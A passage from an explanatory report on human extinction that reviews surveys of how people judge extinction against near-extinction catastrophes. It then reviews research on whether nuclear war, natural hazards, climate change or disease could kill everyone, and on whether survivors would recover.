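The team repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and ran the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students. They also gave those two versions to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, mostly recruited through the effective altruism movement's newsletter and related social media groups. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

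| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

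The American results followed the British pattern at lower levels, except that the effect of sterilisation was less certain. If sterilisation had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 29 and 19 per cent would appear about 6 per cent of the time (p = 0.059), just above the usual 5 per cent limit. The original team ran all of these replications.

People who prioritize existential risk tended to find extinction uniquely bad even without reading the utopia text. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this view may be a key motive for working to prevent extinction. Joining the movement to prevent extinction could equally lead people to the view, since they are likely to encounter Parfit's argument there.

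The question also doesn't measure how much greater one difference is than the other. Someone who thinks the move from 80 per cent deaths to extinction is nine-tenths as bad as the first 80 per cent of deaths gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is a hundredth as bad. A person can therefore deny that extinction is "uniquely bad" in this sense and still consider it nearly twice as bad as the smaller catastrophe.

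### What the different versions can separate

In a 2018 talk, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert said that people might reject Parfit's answer because they feel strongly for the victims, or because they give little weight to the lost future. The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to weaken the feeling for victims, and the other two to make people think more about the future. All four raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, so he concluded that both explanations were partly right.

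These versions don't separate people's motives that well. People probably feel less for a zebra than for a person, but they are also used to thinking of wild animals as species to conserve. Someone who gives special weight to the loss of the last fifth of the zebras may want zebras to exist, much as Frick wants humanity to exist, without thinking about the happiness of unborn zebras. The sterilisation version removes the killing but adds the harm Scheffler described, living on without successors. A participant could therefore find the last step terrible while caring only about people already alive.

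The utopia version changes what participants are told about the future as well as what they focus on. In the control version, they have to guess whether survivors would recover. Someone who accepts Parfit's whole argument but gives the survivors less than an even chance of recovering should say that the first 80 per cent of deaths make the greater difference. The utopia text removes that uncertainty by guaranteeing recovery. It also guarantees a superb future and adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Any of these additions could have changed participants' answers. Schubert called the utopia text "a very strong manipulation" and doubted that a milder one would have persuaded as many people.

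He thought that pessimism about the future might be a main reason why people care so little about losing it. He found this encouraging, because information can correct pessimism more easily than it can change a deep moral conviction. The evidence for pessimism is mixed. In an early survey that he mentioned in the talk, people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, but the 183 Americans in the published study expected it to be slightly better. Those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51.

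Another problem is that only people who gave the expected ranking went on to the main question. Some of those excluded may have misread the task, but others may have meant their answer, perhaps because they would rather everyone died than have survivors live through the aftermath. Among the Oxford students, 34 of 99 were excluded from the control version but only 15 of 97 from the utopia version, so the remaining groups may differ systematically despite random assignment.

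Suppose, as a worst case, that everyone who dropped out of the British control group would have called extinction uniquely bad, and that nobody who dropped out of the other groups would have. The control share would rise to 37 per cent (94 of 257), and the others would fall to 38 per cent for sterilisation, 39 for the reminder, 40 for zebras and 67 for utopia. Under this extreme assumption, the dropouts could account for nearly all of the smaller effects, but not the effect of the utopia text.

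All four changes also shift judgements in the same direction. No participant read a reminder to think of the victims, or a text in which the survivors' descendants lived under a permanent dictatorship. When an audience member asked in 2018 about a version that emphasised suffering, Schubert said the team had not considered one.

### How much priority people give to extinction

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked how much society should do about extinction, in five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Of those who answered a question about whether extinction within a century would be good or bad, 66 to 70 per cent said bad, 7 to 9 per cent said good, and the rest said neither.

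Coleman and colleagues asked people in the United States and China how likely human extinction is this century. The median answers were 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though the difference could be due to chance. They then asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the very highest priority from governments and society. The median answers were 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. In both countries, most participants thought extinction was less likely than it would have to be to deserve that priority.

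Yet 63 per cent of the same American sample agreed, when asked separately, that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Since 71 per cent had required a higher probability of extinction than they estimated, at least a third must have agreed that reducing the risk should come first while also giving answers that implied extinction was too unlikely to deserve that priority. People seem to have agreed with an appealing statement without comparing extinction with anything else.

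When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Opinions varied more about extinction than about any other issue. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, compared with 2.29 if answers had been spread evenly over all eight places, so many people must have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom.

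Indifference to future generations cannot fully explain the low average. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people already alive, which should easily outweigh most problems of law and order. Doubts about what money can achieve may explain more of it. In the first American study, 92 per cent thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask how large a reduction people thought possible.

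They also tried to change people's priorities by reasoning with them. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. This comparison, meant to show how much larger extinction is, lowered the median probability people required before giving extinction top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer spending on current social problems) to +3 (strongly prefer spending on extinction), the average was 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

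In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected values. Afterwards, 85 per cent of them got at least two of three practice problems right. The lesson hardly changed their spending preferences or how likely they thought extinction had to be to come first, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent. As a result, more of them than before thought that extinction was not likely enough to come first.

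The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, describes judgements about priority as "relatively fixed". Neither lesson changed them much, but a comparison between the experiments suggests they are less fixed than that. Participants who received no lesson averaged 0.54 on the spending scale in one experiment and −0.68 in the other, although both experiments recruited Americans from the same survey platform, two months apart. The questions before the scale differed, which may have affected people's answers far more than either lesson did.

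None of the five studies asked about catastrophes with survivors. People might also require a 30 per cent chance before giving top priority to preventing a war that would kill 80 per cent of humanity. If so, they do not treat extinction as special. Coleman and colleagues recommend making that comparison.

### How far to trust the percentages

Other surveys suggest that many people make up a number on the spot. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans in 2018, the median estimates of the chance of extinction were 1 per cent within 50 years, 5 per cent within 100 and 20 per cent within 500. Respondents reported fairly high confidence in these figures, yet 49 volunteered that they rarely or never thought about the subject. The paper also reports that Spencer Greenberg had earlier asked two groups of over 200 people an identically worded question and got a median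 of 1 per cent from one and less than a thousandth of 1 per cent from the other.

People's answers also depend on which hazard they are asked about. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a survey that asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without offering a list. Elsey and Moss estimate that 58 per cent of the public would name climate change, 42 per cent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent pandemics and 9 per cent AI. When the polling firm YouGov supplied a list in 2023, 17 per cent chose AI. In an earlier survey that Elsey and Moss cite, the median American gave a 15 per cent chance of extinction from AI alone by 2100, three times the median that Coleman and colleagues' American participants gave for all causes combined.

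"The end of the world" is an even looser phrase. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans surveyed by the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues expected it in their lifetime. But Billet told the broadcaster DW, in an interview reprinted in LatestLY's *American Apocalypse*, that only some of them meant human extinction. Others meant the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Someone who expects a utopia may not regard the end of the world as a loss.

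*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered questions before and after a public lecture event at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, and they agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority. They had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than the general public, so the result is weak evidence of how a random group would react. Better evidence may come from a project that began in May 2025 with plans for nationally representative surveys and experiments in the United States. ORI's *The End of the World*, which describes the project, calls the existing literature "scanty".

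### Evidence about value, or only about attention

Most participants in these experiments share the intuition that McMahan and Roberts discuss, since they call extinction bad and judge it worse than a catastrophe with survivors. Justifying a focus on extinction requires the stronger claim that losing the last survivors is far worse than the losses before it. Most people reject that claim when they are not prompted.

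Schubert and colleagues do not think people would still reject Parfit's view on reflection. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert says that people focus by default on immediate harm, and that their views on extinction "may be relatively unstable". The best evidence for this is that the reminder more than doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, though it told them little they couldn't have worked out for themselves. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were also more likely to agree with Parfit. If people overlooked the future when they first answered, their answers are little evidence about its value.

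But attention cannot be the whole explanation. After the reminder, half of the British participants and 61 per cent of the Americans still thought that the first 80 per cent of deaths made the greater difference. A third of the Americans thought so even when told that survivors would recover and their descendants would live in utopia. Some may have read carelessly or doubted that this would happen. Others may hold something like a person-affecting view. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world becomes better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale where 4 was neutral, which is weak support for a claim that the total view depends on.

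A change of mind also doesn't show which answer was mistaken. A text about the long-term future leads people to think about the future, and an equally vivid text about 6.4 billion deaths might lead them to think about the victims again. Parfit's supporters can reply that the future really is at stake, so reminding people of it corrects an omission rather than introducing a bias. This is a fair defense of the reminder, which mentions only possibilities. But the utopia text assumes the most hopeful answer to questions that are still open, so people who agree with Parfit after reading it are agreeing about an imaginary world. Their agreement does suggest that many people accept the moral step in his argument once they take the factual steps as given.

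Policy makers may care about public opinion even if it is poor evidence about value. In the first American sample in Coleman and colleagues' studies, the median guess was that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risk, and the median preference was for 11 per cent. A commenter on the 2018 survey pointed out that people might ask for more spending on almost anything if the question mentions nothing else, so 11 per cent is not a serious budget. People can also want more spending simply because they care about those now alive, without sharing Parfit's view of the last step.

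## Studies of whether war, disease, climate or asteroids could kill everyone

Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare losing 80 per cent of humanity with losing everyone, but didn't ask which was more likely. Researchers have described several plausible ways for billions of people to die but far fewer for everyone to die, and most of those require a technology nobody has built yet or several disasters at once.

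### Three layers of defence

A hazard has to get past three defences before it can cause extinction, according to Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global one, by which they mean one severe enough to threaten the future of civilisation. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending the species. Write c for the chance that a hazard causes a catastrophe in some period, g for the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e for the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The chance of extinction is

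p = c × g × e.

If c is 10 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 0.1 per cent, the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 in 20 but the chance of extinction is 1 in 20,000.

The value of e, the share of global catastrophes that kill everyone, also determines how much lasting damage catastrophes with survivors must do to matter as much as extinction. The break-even loss is E/C, which equals e/(1 − e), or about e when e is small. If one global catastrophe in a thousand kills everyone, the other 999 together do as much harm to the long-run future as that one if each removes about 0.1 per cent of the future's value.

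Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the formula to decide where to spend money. Halving any one of the three factors halves p, so a planner should look for the one that is easiest to halve. A large asteroid does global damage as soon as it hits, which makes g almost 1 and hard to change, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food. With a big enough budget, the cheap options in each layer run out, so it makes sense to fund all three.

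Their calculation counts only extinction. Halving c or g also halves the number of catastrophes with survivors, but halving e may help very few people. A bunker that saves a few hundred people, for example, lowers e without helping the billions outside it. Someone who also cares about deaths in catastrophes with survivors therefore has more reason to favour prevention and response than someone who cares only about extinction.

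Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify hazards by how they might finish everyone off:

- The hazard is everywhere that people could live, like the radiation from a nearby stellar explosion.
- People carry it with them, as they carry a disease.
- Someone deliberately hunts down the survivors, which is one of the fears about advanced AI.
- It ruins the environment, so that survivors cannot grow food or raise enough children.
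- It destroys some ability that their descendants turn out to need, perhaps thousands of years later.

The last survivors of a catastrophe are hard to kill because they are the people best protected from it, such as submarine crews, isolated peoples, and anyone with several years of stored food. If a hundred isolated communities each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If they all depend on the same thing and live or die together, the chance is 90 per cent. Much of the disagreement about extinction is about which of these two cases a hazard resembles.

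### Nuclear war

Johannes Kattan argues in an article in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022) that nuclear blasts alone could not kill everyone. A typical Russian warhead has 27 times the explosive power of the Nagasaki bomb but destroys only nine times the area, because much of the energy goes upwards. The warring states would aim many of their weapons at the same military sites, and might not attack South America, Africa or Australia at all. Fallout also looks insufficient. Above-ground tests released about 500 megatons before 1971, and the average exposure worldwide stayed well below natural background radiation. Kattan expects a nuclear war to cause more cancer and birth defects than the tests did, but not human extinction.

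That leaves nuclear winter. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that if smoke from burning cities reaches the stratosphere, it stays up for years and spreads around the globe, because no rain falls there to wash it out.

Two groups of scientists disagree about how bad this would be. One includes researchers at Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. The other works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first nuclear weapons. In 2022 members of the Rutgers group, working with crop and fishery specialists, published the estimates below. The first three rows are for wars between India and Pakistan. The last is for a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, with attacks on China as well.

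| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 | Share of the 6.7 billion people in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

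The largest war studied would lower average temperatures over farmland by almost 15°C, and three or four years later the main crops would yield about 90 per cent fewer calories. About 1.4 billion people would still have food.

The number of deaths from hunger depends on how people respond. The model assumes that countries stop trading food, that everyone has eaten the stored food by the end of the first year, and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. Each country then gives enough food to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. Real governments would probably ration less efficiently. The model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would raise the toll. But it also leaves out switching to hardier crops, building greenhouses and growing seaweed, which could lower it.

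The Los Alamos group disputes an earlier step, how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres up, their climate model gave much the same cooling as earlier studies. When they also simulated the fires, these produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far short of the usual assumption, but most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere and soon came down. Global temperatures changed noticeably only in the first five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

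So the disagreement is mostly about how high the smoke rises, which depends on the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) also attributes the disagreement to the fires. It finds that the groups differ over the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city.

The Los Alamos result applies to the first row of the table, where 4 per cent of people go hungry, and doesn't contradict the figure of 5.3 billion. The simulation covered only a hundred small weapons, so it doesn't show that smoke from much larger fires would also stay low. If it did stay low, even a war between the United States and Russia might kill hundreds of millions rather than billions.

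The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the matter. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond, and warned that errors build up from one step to the next. It left out fallout. It recommended that US agencies support projects to compare the competing models.

Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist in the group that expects severe cooling, has one of the most pessimistic views. In the abstract for a Stanford lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he writes that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could be ten times those from the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet", though even this is not a prediction of extinction. Kattan notes that the scientists who build these models do not claim that nuclear winter would kill everyone, and that some of them, including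 Alan Robock of Rutgers, deny that it would.

Their own results suggest that this is because Australia keeps growing wheat even in the largest war, since cooler weather there does the crop little harm and may help it. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. The dispute about soot therefore makes a very large difference to g, the chance that a nuclear war becomes a global catastrophe, but a much smaller one to e. On either side's figures, nuclear war is far more likely to kill most people, or a large minority of them, than to kill everyone.

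### Asteroids, volcanoes and the record of survival

We can estimate the chance of extinction from natural hazards without knowing anything about asteroids or volcanoes. Our ancestors survived all these hazards for a very long time, which would have been unlikely if the yearly risk of extinction had been high.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of time humans have survived to estimate an upper bound on the yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is μ, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − μ)ᵀ. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years. If μ were 1 in 870,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about 10 per cent. A higher μ would make it even less likely, so they concluded that the true figure is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

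The bound is looser if we use only our own species. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years, and the same calculation then gives 1 in 87,000 a year, or 1 in 870 a century. The choice of record is debatable because every other species of *Homo* has died out. The longer record shows that at least one species always survived, which doesn't directly measure the risk to the only one left.

Seth Baum (2023) objects that the bound does not account for how the old hazards would interact with modern civilisation. An eruption that foragers could walk away from might now stop the harvests and shipping that billions of people depend on. He is right that the record cannot show how many people such an event would kill today, but his objection is weaker against the bound on extinction. There are now far more people than there were foragers, living in many more places, and some of them still feed themselves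 without shipping or electricity. Modern fragility would substantially raise the chance of extinction only if it harmed those people too, perhaps because collapse elsewhere led to wars or industrial accidents that reached them.

The record also puts no limit on how often near-extinctions happen, because a species could lose nine-tenths of its members many times in two million years and still survive. Some scientists once thought humans had nearly died out 74,000 years ago, when the Toba volcano erupted in what is now Indonesia, but later evidence makes this unlikely. Estimates of how often eruptions of that size occur range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million years.

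Smaller eruptions are much more common. Tambora, also in Indonesia, cooled the world's land by about 1.9°C in 1816 and contributed to famines in Europe, India and China. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* puts the chance of an eruption at least that large at about one in six per century. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone. Vast lava flows that continue for hundreds of thousands of years may be able to, since they probably played a large part in three of the five great mass extinctions. They begin only once every 20 to 30 million years.

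Asteroids are the best understood of these hazards, because astronomers can look for them. They have traced the paths of about 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the chance that one of that size hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at 1 in a million. These figures suggest that at most about one such impact in eight would be an existential catastrophe. Baum has proposed that planners also worry about asteroids as small as 100 metres, which hit the Earth far more often. If those impacts count as dangerous, a much smaller share of dangerous impacts would kill everyone.

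The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres wide. Ord thinks another of that size could threaten our survival, though some researchers expect that a few human populations would live through it.

### Climate change

Global warming is slow, which gives people time to respond. Its effects are also uneven, and extreme heat would make parts of the tropics very dangerous before it did the same near the poles. Ord and MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of human extinction from climate change is very low. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza (2018) reviewed the literature on the loss of other species and found growing doubt that it threatens humanity's existence, short of something as extreme as losing 90 per cent of biodiversity.

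Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) complain that these conclusions rest on too little research. They call the worst outcomes of climate change, among which they include extinction, "dangerously unexplored". In one model, for example, the low clouds that cool the Earth broke up when carbon dioxide reached about three times today's level, adding another 8°C of warming. The scientists who built the model stressed how uncertain this result was.

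How reassuring it is that nobody has described a convincing path from warming to extinction depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose the chance that such a path exists is initially 2 per cent. If research so far would have found an existing path half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If research would have found it only one time in ten, the chance is still 1.8 per cent. Kemp and colleagues are therefore right that the lack of a known path proves little, but it doesn't follow that the risk is large. Someone can think direct extinction very unlikely and still want more study of the extreme cases.

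Their other argument seems stronger. Climate change may make wars, famines and epidemics more likely or harder to contain. If so, it does its damage by raising c and g for other hazards, and a table of risks that lists climate change on its own line would leave out most of that damage.

### Disease

By one estimate, diseases brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas, but peoples across both continents survived. Something close to Parfit's near-extinction war has therefore happened on the scale of two continents.

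Researchers think a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction. It would have to reach almost everyone, including isolated people, and kill or sterilise almost all of them. Kattan adds that a very lethal disease tends to run out of people to infect. Disease contributed to fewer than 4 per cent of the known extinctions of other species between 1500 and 2008, often alongside other causes.

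Diseases that people have deliberately made worse are harder to judge, because our ancestors never faced them and so we can't use their survival to bound the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the chance that such a disease would be the main cause of extinction "extremely low" without ruling it out, whereas Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century. Ord also counts collapses from which people never recover, so the two claims are closer than they look, but they still reflect very different levels of worry. Thorstad has argued that Ord's figure is too high, though none of these writers has data on an event of this kind.

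COVID-19 provided evidence that isolation can work. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other places about 194. The difference was larger between places whose governments tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, which had about 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal in 2020 and 2021, and the rest, which had about 167 more. But those governments could detect the disease and had time to act, and supplies kept arriving by ship. A much worse pandemic might take away both advantages.

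### Small groups, refuges and islands

A few survivors may not be enough to continue the species. Biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of lasting for a stated time the minimum viable population. No single number fits every disaster. A small group may suffer from inbreeding or bad luck, such as a run of years with few births or an accident that kills most of its young women. The danger from these depends on how fast the group can grow, how harsh its surroundings are, and whether it can find other groups. For example, ten thousand people in one valley have a better chance than ten thousand scattered in families that never meet.

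A surviving population's growth rate can matter more than its starting size. Suppose conditions after a disaster are so bad that each generation is 20 per cent smaller than the one before. Parfit's 80 million survivors would dwindle to one person in about 82 generations, or roughly 2,000 years. A group of 800 would take 30 generations. The larger population starts with 100,000 times as many people but lasts less than three times as long, and both die out unless conditions improve. If each generation were instead slightly larger than the last, even the small group might do well, provided it survived the first few dangerous decades.

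This is one reason to build refuges in advance. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground shelters that are isolated, self-sufficient and always staffed, so nobody has to reach them in time. Beckstead doubted they would add much, because submarines, existing shelters and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection.

The disagreement is over whether people in a refuge would survive a catastrophe that killed everyone else. If one global catastrophe in a thousand would otherwise kill everyone, and a refuge would survive half of those, the refuge cuts the share that cause extinction to one in 2,000. If it would survive only one in fifty, the share barely changes. Refuges seem most useful against disease or a few years without harvests. A submarine crew can avoid both for a while but eventually has to come ashore for food, whereas a shelter with ten years of supplies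 could outlast most of a nuclear winter. Nobody has shown how a refuge could stay hidden from an enemy determined to find it.

Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand nuclear war, asteroid impacts, large eruptions, pandemics, or the loss of electricity and other infrastructure. They counted a catastrophe as global if it kills at least 10 per cent of people. Australia came out best and New Zealand also featured prominently, but no place was safe from every threat. Isolation lets an island close its borders to a disease, but leaves it short of spare parts, medicine and fuel if industry fails elsewhere. A large industrial base helps a country make unusual foods if a catastrophe blocks sunlight, but also makes it depend on digital systems that a cyberattack could disable.

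They also warn that Australia and New Zealand appear so often partly because a small group of researchers has studied them closely. Uruguay might do nearly as well, but few people have checked.

Even the countries expected to cope best could face famine. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that New Zealand's present output of frost-resistant crops could not feed all its citizens after a nuclear war. It recommends growing more of them, using greenhouses, or relying on animals that eat hardy grass. The survival of the species requires much less, since feeding only half of New Zealand's people would still keep millions alive. Studies of resilience usually assess whether a society could keep working and look after everyone, so a poor result is weak evidence that nobody would survive.

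### Several disasters at once

Almost all of these studies examine one hazard at a time. A crop model, for example, estimates how harvests would change if sunlight dimmed, but leaves out the epidemic that might follow among hungry people. Jehn and colleagues point out that one nuclear war could bring dark skies, electromagnetic pulses that knock out power grids, and a pandemic among weakened survivors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause failures in food, water, energy and finance far from any explosion.

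A global catastrophe might disable the defences against the next one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this danger with the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became so crowded that aircraft could not use the separate taxiing and take-off routes that normally prevent collisions, and two planes collided on the runway. The attack alone would not have caused the collision, but it disabled this defence.

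One catastrophe can also make others less likely. Kattan argues that a catastrophe which reduces human activity also reduces many man-made dangers, just as carbon emissions fell during the lockdowns of 2020. That is plausible for hazards that depend on a busy industrial economy, but a war does not remove the weapons left in storage. Survivors of a nuclear war might also be unable to deflect an asteroid, but even if that lasted a century, the chance that a kilometre-wide one would hit Earth in that time is only about 1 in 120,000. The combinations to worry about are those in which one disaster makes another more likely.

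The size of that effect could determine where most of the extinction risk lies. Suppose a global war and a global pandemic each have a 5 per cent chance of happening this century, and either alone kills everyone one time in a thousand. Together they contribute a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. Suppose also that if a pandemic strikes within ten years after a war, the combination kills everyone one time in ten. If the two events are independent, the chance of that sequence is about 1 in 4,000, so it adds about 1 in 40,000 to the risk of extinction. If a war makes a pandemic in the following decade ten times likelier, the sequence adds about 1 in 4,000, more than twice the risk from the war and the pandemic separately.

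No one knows which of these is closer to the truth, and we can't find out by modelling either hazard alone. In the case where a war makes a pandemic ten times more likely, preventing the war would remove about six-sevenths of the total extinction risk, even though the war by itself would almost certainly leave survivors.

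## Evidence on whether survivors would recover

Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors of a near-extinction catastrophe regaining most of the future that humanity had before. Recovery can mean regaining population, technology, or institutions and values at least as good as the ones lost. Most writing on the subject is about technology. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that "recovery" has no standard definition and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains enough technology to cause its own collapse. That definition leaves out institutions and values, so a slave state on the verge of building nuclear weapons would meet it.

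### What followed earlier disasters

No recorded catastrophe has been on the scale of Parfit's wars. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video summary of the collapse chapter of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), puts the worst death tolls on record at no more than 20 per cent of the world's population. Jim Terry, in a forum comment, gives 20 to 25 per cent for the Mongol conquests. The *End Notes* to MacAskill's book cite an estimate of just over 10 per cent for the same conquests, and warn that historians often derive ancient death tolls from crude guesses about population size. At best, then, the record shows that humanity as a whole can recover from losing about a quarter of its members.

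The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and about a tenth of the world's people. According to A Happier World, Europe's population recovered after two centuries, and the plague did little harm to its technology or economy. That is encouraging, but the plague left fields, ploughs and mills intact. Most survivors already knew how to farm, and they had more land each. They also came from societies with high birth rates. According to the author's comment on *Population after a catastrophe*, such disasters are a fair test of Malthusian models but don't help much with societies where birth rates have already fallen.

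Recovery from a larger loss would be very slow at a medieval pace. If the plague killed half of Europe, the population doubled over the next 200 years. After a war that killed 99 per cent of people, the survivors would have to double their numbers between six and seven times to reach the pre-war population, which would take about 1,300 years at that rate.

The epidemics that killed perhaps 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas came much closer to Parfit's case, though nobody knows the true death toll. In central Mexico, the indigenous population kept falling for roughly a century after the Spanish arrived. The survival of indigenous peoples is good evidence that a 90 per cent loss need not lead to extinction.

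The epidemics in the Americas are much weaker evidence about rebuilding, because the survivors never had the chance to rebuild alone. Invaders took their land and destroyed the Aztec and Inca states, but also brought iron tools, horses and eventually factories. After a global catastrophe, there would be no outsiders to harm or help the survivors. The Americas now hold about a billion people and some of the world's richest economies. The two continents have more than recovered in population and industry, but the societies that suffered the epidemics mostly did not recover.

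The collapse of a state is a different kind of case, because most of its people may survive. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, cites the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. Nobody has a reliable death toll for the best-known examples. Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, the Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece and the Hittite empire fell, while Egypt and Assyria grew much weaker. The Greeks stopped writing for several centuries, then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. Rome, the first city to pass a million inhabitants, shrank sharply in the fifth century and didn't exceed its old peak until the 1930s. But European technology had overtaken ancient Rome's long before then, so the size of one city is a poor measure of recovery.

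In both cases, people elsewhere kept the skills that the collapsed society lost. Hiroshima is an even clearer example of outside help, because the rest of Japan was still there to provide it. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 per cent of the buildings. Yet a bank reopened and some trains were running within days, and the population returned to its old level within a decade. Survivors of a global catastrophe could count on similar help only if the catastrophe spared some region, as the studies of Australia and New Zealand suggest it might.

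Modern societies may also fall further than ancient ones. A medieval village grew most of its own food, whereas a city today relies on power, transport and payment systems that depend on each other. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that a certain kind of complexity can make a society fragile enough to create existential risk. Such fragility would make collapse more likely, but it doesn't imply that survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a claim of permanent loss requires evidence about why people would remain unable to restore what they had.

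### Whether the survivors would last

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) is the most detailed attempt to work out what would happen to the survivors. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power and government, produce little or nothing for more than six months. She asks whether each of three catastrophes, starting from a population of 8 billion, would lead to extinction within about a generation.

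| Killed at first | Left alive | Other damage | Survivors Rodriguez expects in the following years or decades | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | 10 to 100 million, if civilisation collapses everywhere | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
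| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling, possibly biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

The first row is the most surprising. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere with 4 billion people still alive, but if it did, she expects only about 1 per cent of humanity to survive, as in Parfit's 99 per cent war. The pandemic would have killed half of humanity, and the collapse would kill nearly all the rest. A catastrophe's initial death toll can therefore be a poor guide to whether it ends in near-extinction.

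She thinks collapse could happen partly because efficient systems share their spare capacity. In one experiment she describes, people ran imaginary power companies that each supplied ten cities. Companies that could send surplus power between cities were 35 times more likely to black out all ten at once.

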